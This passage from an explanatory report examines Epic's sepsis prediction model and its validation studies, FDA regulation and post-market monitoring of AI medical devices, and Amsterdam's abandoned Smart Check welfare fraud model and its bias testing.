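The most likely reason is how Epic defined sepsis when it designed the model. Singh explained in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI, that Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, although billing practices vary. Epic also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

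Medication orders were among the model's inputs, which made the problem worse. Once a doctor ordered antibiotics, the score could rise and the model could appear to have detected the illness. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, using only scores from before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture. Earlier scores are also based on less data, so doctors' orders may not explain the whole drop.

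Epic's testing was unlikely to expose the flaw, because it used the same definition of sepsis as the training. The imaginary bank's loan model passed its test for much the same reason. Researchers at Michigan's hospital, an Epic customer, found the flaw during monitoring, when they used a different definition and checked when the alerts arrived.

### What version 2 changed

Epic began developing a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

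The definition of sepsis also changed. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) quotes Epic as saying it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it developed the first model. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection and the patient's organs are working measurably worse. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody tests or treats for infection still doesn't count as a case.

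Hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, trained it on about 250,000 encounters. Hospitals that do this end up with different models, and Epic's published accuracy may not apply to any of them. This makes local validation, in which a hospital tests the model on its own patients, more important.

The new version helps only hospitals that install it. Harris Health, a public system in Houston, introduced version 1 in December 2022, after Epic had released the replacement. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers Harris Health's two emergency departments during 2023. An alert came in the six hours before sepsis in only 14.7% of cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were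 using version 2 and that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Four health systems, four results

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2 so far. It was prospective, using scores the model produced in live operation, and covered 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each trained the model on their own data. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers chose the threshold in each that caught 60% of cases.

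| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and did worse everywhere, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The redesign also fixed much of the timing problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, version 2's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

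The thresholds are the best argument for local validation, because if Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department and worse in the two specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of version 1 in nine hospitals, which found a similar pattern, with worse results where more patients had cancer or several conditions.

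These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Version 2 is unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the share of cases caught there falls from 60% to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that the alerts may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. More patients would have met the definition of sepsis as a result, making the model look more accurate than it was. But sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

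### Definitions and units

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham and checked its scores against three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 encounters. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. At a threshold of 9, about 11% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 and 7% under the Medicare definition. The Medicare definition gave the higher AUC, but fewer than half as many cases met it as met Sepsis-3, so more of the alerts were false.

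The unit of evaluation can make an even larger difference. Most studies give each patient one score, usually the highest, and test whether it identified the right people. Doctors, however, receive alerts hour by hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. When evaluated by patient, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one. When evaluated hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an AUC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for each true one. These hospitals had not trained the model on their own data, which probably made the results worse.

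### Staff and workflow

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce alert fatigue, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. A false alert on admission could silence a correct one later in the day.

Staff may ignore the alerts anyway. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, reports that employees at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The reasons included alert fatigue, workload and the model's errors.

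The best threshold also depends on how many patients staff have time to see. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated a sepsis alarm using data from eight New York hospitals. Staff had time to spare when there were too few alerts, and when there were too many, patients without sepsis took up attention that others needed. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit, measured as the number of patients with sepsis who received attention. In some conditions a model with an AUC of 0.806 did better than one with 0.826, so a hospital that bought the model with the highest AUC could have chosen the less effective one.

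An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists who can evaluate models like this one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Large university hospitals already have them, but a small hospital may have to rely on the vendor.

### Do patients do better?

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department in 2019. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared 285 patients whose care included the alarm with 313 who received standard care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alarm and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alarm group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 with standard care. The difference in hospital deaths was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference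 in length of stay, as Hospital Pharmacy Europe noted.

Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, was less careful in Siwicki's interview, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. She said that the patients "had a shorter length of stay and lived longer" and that the trial ended early because the approach was working so well. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate benefits.

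The trial tested the software together with a pharmacist's review. In *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, Cheney describes how the system notified a pharmacist, who reviewed the patient's chart, spoke to the doctor and, if they suspected sepsis, sped up the blood tests and antibiotics. The pharmacist may have been responsible for most of the benefit. The pharmacist also filtered out false alarms and had the authority to speed up treatment, which may explain how a model that performed so poorly at Michigan could be useful in Cleveland.

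A before-and-after study of the same model found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. Dutta and colleagues consider this result prone to bias because the study identified patients by billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led to milder cases being counted.

Research on other sepsis alarms is mixed. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research related to nursing, describes a randomised rollout of septic shock alerts that had no material effect on early treatment, time to antibiotics or shock.

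No comparable trial of version 2 seems to exist. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and clinicians at Mass General Brigham never saw the scores. There is good evidence that version 2 ranks patients better than the old version, but a hospital that installs it to save lives is still relying heavily on a Cleveland trial of 598 patients, which tested the old version with a pharmacist involved.

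## How the US regulates medical AI that changes after approval

Epic replaced its sepsis model after a few years, and hospitals can now retrain the new version on their own patients' data. Changes like these are hard to regulate for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States. The FDA judges a device at a single point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). This approach works less well for software that may get several new versions a year than for a device such as a hip implant.

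A program can also become less accurate without any update. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* lists the usual causes of this drift as changes in patients, data collection, clinical routines and computer systems. One COVID-19 diagnostic model had an AUC of about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use, but it ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, according to the review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

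### The total product lifecycle approach

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices so far are in the middle class and reach the market through "510(k)" clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the "de novo" route. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Under all three routes, a significant later change normally requires another submission.

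In 2019 the FDA proposed a "total product lifecycle" approach for AI software. The maker would follow good practice in handling data and training models, and the FDA would review the product before sale. The maker would then manage the risks of each change, monitor the product's performance in real use, and share the results with users and the agency. In January 2025 the FDA followed with draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers* reports that the agency wants makers to consult it "early and often" during development.

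Makers must register their devices, run a quality system and report adverse events, but the recommendations in FDA guidance are not binding. The predetermined change control plan has the firmest legal basis of any part of this framework, because Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

### A change control plan, step by step

A change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes along with the device. The maker can then release those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their impact.

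The FDA authorised Caption Guidance, one of the first AI devices with such a plan, through the de novo route in February 2020. The software helps a nurse or doctor take an ultrasound scan of an adult's heart by showing how to move the probe and estimating whether the picture is good enough for a diagnosis. Before authorisation, eight nurses without ultrasound experience tested it on 240 patients.

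Suppose the maker wants to improve the estimate of picture quality by retraining the software on more scans. The details that follow are invented, but the steps come from the FDA's guidance.

The maker first describes which part of the software it will retrain, how often, and what should improve. It also states whether every customer will get the same version or each hospital will get its own. A promise to "improve performance" would be too vague, because the FDA could not tell what it was approving.

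The second part, the test protocol, sets out where the new scans will come from, how the maker will keep test scans separate from training scans, what score a new version must reach, and how users will learn about the update. The maker sets the required score before it has a new version, which makes it harder to choose a score to suit that version.

The impact assessment compares the device with and without the change, and sets the benefits against the risks. It also has to consider what several changes do together, which is easy to get wrong. Say the authorised version correctly recognises 92% of usable pictures, and the protocol allows each new version to score up to one percentage point less than the last. After five updates the figure could be

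92% − 5 × 1% = 87%,

although every update passed. If the protocol compares each version with the authorised one instead, the figure can never fall below 91%.

| Change to the ultrasound software | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Retraining that the plan describes, with a passing score | Release it, keep records and inform users as the plan requires |
| The same retraining, with a failing score | Keep the old version in use |
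| A new function that diagnoses heart failure | Make a new submission |
| Extension from adults to children | Make a new submission |
| A lower pass mark in the plan itself | Normally make a new submission |

The imaginary bank set its own limit, whereas the FDA approves the limit for a medical AI. The maker still runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed, as the bank did. The FDA can inspect the records later, but it does not review each update before it reaches patients. A plan built on unrepresentative scans would therefore let the same fault through in every update.

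Most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a "missed opportunity". Makers without a plan have to either file a new submission or leave the product as it is, so some known weaknesses may go unfixed for longer than necessary.

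### Software outside the device rules

Much of the software in a hospital never goes through this process. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administration, general wellness, patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excludes some clinical decision support software, which advises doctors or nurses. To qualify, this software must, among other things, let the professional independently review the basis for its advice.

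Epic's sepsis alarm shows how hard this condition is to apply. Clinicians make the decision, but a nurse who receives only a score cannot easily check the reasoning behind it.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and wellness products, a change the Congressional Research Service describes as somewhat deregulatory. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave a single recommendation generally counted as a device, while one that offered a list of options might not. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the program meets the other conditions. The law itself has not changed, but more software can reach clinicians without FDA review.

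Models that hospitals build for themselves are another difficult case. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models built at academic medical centres, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August, the agency published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices, Edwards (2026) reported in *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*.

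### What happens after release

The number of authorised AI devices grew from 950 in November 2024 to more than 1,600 two years later. The later figure comes from *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), an article by a doctor who writes about medical AI.

Very few of these devices have evidence that they improve patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Not every device needs that kind of study, since a tool that sharpens scans may only need evidence that the scans are sharper. Even so, three is a very low number for products that often influence diagnosis.

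The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of the first 950 devices, 60 of which (about 6%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

The early recalls suggest that many faults were already there when the FDA authorised the device, and that drift was not the main cause. But the figure probably overstates this, because many of the devices were new and there had been little time for late recalls. A recall also depends on somebody noticing the problem, so the other 890 devices may have had faults too.

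Adverse event reports are a poor way to notice a gradual decline in a device's performance. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, sent in December 2025, pointed out that the reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It suggested adding the stability of the algorithm and any mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients. If software that reads scans used to miss 10% of tumours and now misses 15%, it has not broken down, and a radiologist looking at a single scan cannot tell that the rate has changed.

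Hospitals could detect the change by tracking their AI's performance, but many do not. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for drift. It also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

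*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of AI in clinical use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was running. Twelve studies is a small number, and a hospital may have arrangements that its researchers did not write about. The finding is also compatible with the 58.1%, since a vendor or an IT department can monitor a system without asking the doctors who use it.

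Clinicians can oversee medical AI by having a doctor check each output or by having a group review how the system performs over months. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price thinks regulators depend too much on doctors checking each output. The bank's thirty-second reviews had the same weakness. The 12 projects lacked a formal process for group review over time, the kind of oversight that could reveal drift.

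The FDA can order a maker to collect data on a device already on sale, under a provision known as Section 522. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank paper by Coleman (2025), notes that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Coleman proposes concentrating on devices whose outputs give objective grounds for concern. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, generally requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan.

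### The ECRI contract

On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. ECRI is a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology and has collected reports of device problems since 1972.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is seeking hospitals to help develop a way to measure how devices perform over time in clinical use. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. Yesil's article adds that participating hospitals will form an advisory group and that recruitment will run until March 2027. ECRI will then analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. If the 12 months start after recruitment ends, full results will not arrive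 before spring 2028.

The system could provide comparisons of the same device across many hospitals, which almost nobody has today. However, the hospitals that join may not be typical. Those with enough staff to take part are more likely to have noticed problems already, and small hospitals that depend on the vendor may be missing from the data.

The contract also concerns devices, and many of the AI tools that staff use probably fall outside the device rules. In an ECRI survey, the most common tools were programs that write up notes from consultations (37%), decision support inside the patient record (31%) and chatbots (31%). Nine percent of respondents reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. ECRI's older reporting network now accepts reports about AI, so it may receive reports of some problems that the new system does not cover.

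A dashboard can't switch off a device, so someone must have the authority to take it out of use. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who that is before they buy the device.

### Scrutiny before or after approval

Some companies want the FDA to do less before release and more afterwards. In December 2025 the agency invited comments on a petition about certain AI tools for radiology. Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?*, a blog post from a company that sells such tools, explains that the petition would replace repeated reviews before updates with continuing oversight. Other companies oppose new monitoring rules. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said the FDA should build on the quality systems manufacturers already run, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

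One objection to monitoring is that it detects a fault by counting patients the fault has already affected. Suppose a device normally misses 10% of cases of a disease, and an update raises this to 20%. A hospital sees 10 such cases a month and eventually learns which ones the device missed. After three months, it finds about 6 misses instead of the expected 3. At the normal miss rate, 6 or more would occur about 7% of the time, so the hospital might reasonably wait for more data. After six months, it finds about 12 misses instead of 6, and a total that high would occur only about 1.5% of the time at the normal rate. By then the update has caused about 6 extra missed cases.

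If 20 hospitals have the same update and each monitors it alone, together they miss about 120 extra cases in six months. If they pool their data, they find about 40 misses in the first month instead of the expected 20, and can act after about 20 extra misses. This strongly supports a national system such as ECRI's. It also supports testing before release, because a good test on 200 stored cases could have found the same fault without harming anyone.

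No test before release can reproduce every hospital. Medical Device Network reports that many AI devices are tested mainly on old records or fixed benchmarks. Those may come from places with different patients and equipment from the hospitals that use the device. Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds in different health systems, and the company could hardly have worked them out in advance for every customer.

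Pooling alone does not solve this problem. If the miss rate doubles at only one of the 20 hospitals, the group's monthly total rises from 20 misses to 21, and nobody notices. A national system therefore has to report results for each hospital. Even then, a hospital with few cases will need months to detect a problem, so some local faults will harm patients before anyone finds them, whatever the regulator does.

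Each argument is right about a different kind of fault. Pre-market tests are better at catching faults that every copy of the device shares, and local monitoring is needed for those that depend on the hospital. The case for moving scrutiny from pre-market tests to monitoring is weaker, because monitoring after release barely exists. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found that the evidence on live monitoring comes from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology. If the FDA stopped reviewing updates now, it would be replacing an existing safeguard with one that ECRI is still recruiting hospitals to build.

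Change control plans are a better compromise, since the FDA still examines the limits and tests before anyone uses the new version. A maker could reduce the remaining risk by sending each update to two hospitals first. In the example above, the faulty update would then cause about 2 extra missed cases a month instead of 20. However, the two hospitals would have only 20 cases a month to count, so they would need about three months to be reasonably sure of the fault.

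## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Looking for suspicious welfare applications is far more controversial than looking for sepsis in a hospital, particularly in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used an algorithm for years to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), and applicants without citizenship received higher risk scores. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their benefits in full, which often meant tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. By the end of 2025, the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

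Amsterdam wanted to show that a government could model welfare fraud fairly. Its own record was mixed. Until 2007 it visited the home of every welfare applicant, and it later used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk. In 2019 it began designing a replacement called Smart Check. MIT Technology Review investigated the project with two partners, and the Pulitzer Center also published its article as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

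### How Smart Check worked

A caseworker in Amsterdam normally reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, flagging fewer people but finding errors in a larger share of them. The city predicted that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The main aim was to prevent the debt people face when they receive too much and have to pay it back, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

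The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can indirectly reveal ethnicity. A score above 0.56 flagged the application for investigation. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check.

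The city also carried out a human rights assessment, which the EU's AI Act requires for some systems. It consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

The data was the weakest part, because Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations whose labels, the city admitted, were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could learn the same bias. A bias test that relied on similar judgements might not reveal it, much as Epic's own definition of sepsis hid the flaw in its alarm.

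### The bias test and the correction

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then compared the share of each group that the model had wrongly flagged. It made the same comparison for its caseworkers' decisions, which governments rarely do.

The first model was biased against migrants and men. The caseworkers' mistakes fell more heavily on Dutch nationals and women.

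To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants' circumstances and errors. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

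The table shows whom each process wrongly flagged more often, including the results of the live pilot that followed.

| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | Nearly equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

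### Why one kind of fairness can worsen another

The city chose one of several possible measures of fairness. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by that measure it was unfair to the non-Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, which made it unfair to the Dutch by this second measure.

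A simpler example shows how correcting one gap can open another. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and serious errors appear in 200 applications from group A and 100 from group B. The city then makes the model more lenient towards group A.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 8% | 4% | 4% |
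| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 25% | 33% |

Before the change, a flag was equally reliable in both groups, but people in group A were twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. After the change, that risk was equal, but flagged people in group B were more likely to be innocent than flagged people in group A, so they could reasonably complain that the city investigated them on weaker evidence. The model also missed 80 of group A's errors instead of 40.

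Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case in saying that such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed when the true rate of errors differs between groups. If the model correctly flagged only 80 people in group A, both measures would be equal, but the model would miss 60% of the errors in group A and 20% of those in group B. An imperfect model cannot treat groups that differ in this way equally in every respect, but a more accurate one can sometimes narrow several gaps at once.

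Amsterdam chose this correction to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly, since they can be frightening and can delay money that people need. But the correction also substantially increased both the gap in the reliability of flags and the model's existing bias against full-time parents. The city had not checked whether applicants had children, and the journalists discovered the problem later.

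### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than the old process, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. It was also biased again, but in the opposite direction.

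The extra flags probably came from the data. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and that the scores were otherwise accurate. The real odds for someone at the threshold of 0.56 would then be

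(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096,

or a chance of about 9%. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have played a part. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time. The gap would be harder to attribute to chance if wrongful flags were more common than in this example, but 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing many groups.

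This may partly reconcile the journalists' findings with the city's account. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. It also reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which is harder to reconcile with the investigation. The journalists' account is better supported because they published the underlying figures. But both accounts remain uncertain, because the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the tests for the journalists.

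Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" establish that the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about another year to improve it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project, arguing that the model might automate unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was necessary. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April.

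The city had relied mainly on its bias test and the reweighting. The fault probably arose in the data, and city staff found it during the pilot. The published record is less reliable, because the Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than the old process.

### What the Participation Council could do

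The Participation Council consisted of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. It could advise the city on welfare policy, whether or not the city had asked, but it could not block a project.

City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council's members wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They objected to inputs such as year of birth, which they considered discriminatory, and to the lack of democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

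At that rate, the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have included about 48 cases of fraud, and even an unbiased model would have processed the data of the other 1,552 people. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the number of useful flags could have been higher, but reweighting still could not resolve the objection about proportionality.

The city responded to the complaint about inputs by removing age and other variables and taking more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it kept Smart Check's purpose, arguing that catching errors early would keep people out of debt. The council's members didn't accept this argument, and De Koning thought they would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" among them about the benefit system. No elected body had to choose between the two positions before the pilot. City councillors learned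 of the project only in March 2023, after years of work, and Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party felt that officials were informing them rather than asking for a vote.

The city now presents this as a success for participation. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but omits the council's advice to stop, which the platform's longer account includes.

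In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The municipality's published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) sets out the rules for a successor. The city executive appoints its members and must expressly weigh their advice if it arrives on time, but may still reject it. Former Participation Council members cannot join. The municipality says this gives other people a turn.

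A right to appeal individual decisions would probably not have satisfied the critics either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which uses Smart Check as an example, describes research on how benefit recipients see AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

### Did the process work?

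Supporters can point out that the city tested the model, found a problem and stopped after one pilot, whereas the national childcare scandal went on for years. Rotterdam, which used a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam also let outsiders examine its work when it could have kept it private. On this view the pilot served its purpose, although it burdened the applicants it wrongly flagged.

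After stopping the model, the city went back to caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, found this difficult to accept, because many of the criticisms of the model also apply to caseworkers. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

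Critics think the project should have ended much earlier. The Participation Council rejected it about 20 months before the alderman did. The city roughly estimated that the whole project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

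The critics' case is stronger on the question of purpose. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination. If the pilot's figures had been good, the city would probably have continued, and the council's objection would have remained unanswered. The objection may still have been wrong, since a model that worked as planned could have spared many people an investigation. But the city could have asked its elected councillors to settle the question in spring 2022, before spending another year preparing the pilot.

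In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office, the city's executive rejected a ban on algorithms but agreed that high-risk ones should be submitted to it for approval. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later said the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applications. A national commission set up after the childcare scandal has advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

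De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Since July 2025, Amsterdam has used a tool that comes a little closer to that idea, though it helps only people who have already applied for tax relief. Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes how the tool identifies which requests qualify and leaves the final decision to an employee.

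## Driverless taxis: Cruise's 2023 crash and Waymo's school bus recall

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, whereas Amsterdam could cancel Smart Check because caseworkers were still there to do the job. The United States has no equivalent of the FDA's review for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and oversees recalls once the vehicles are on the road. States decide where driverless cars may operate. In California, companies need a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for rides.

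### Nine seconds in San Francisco

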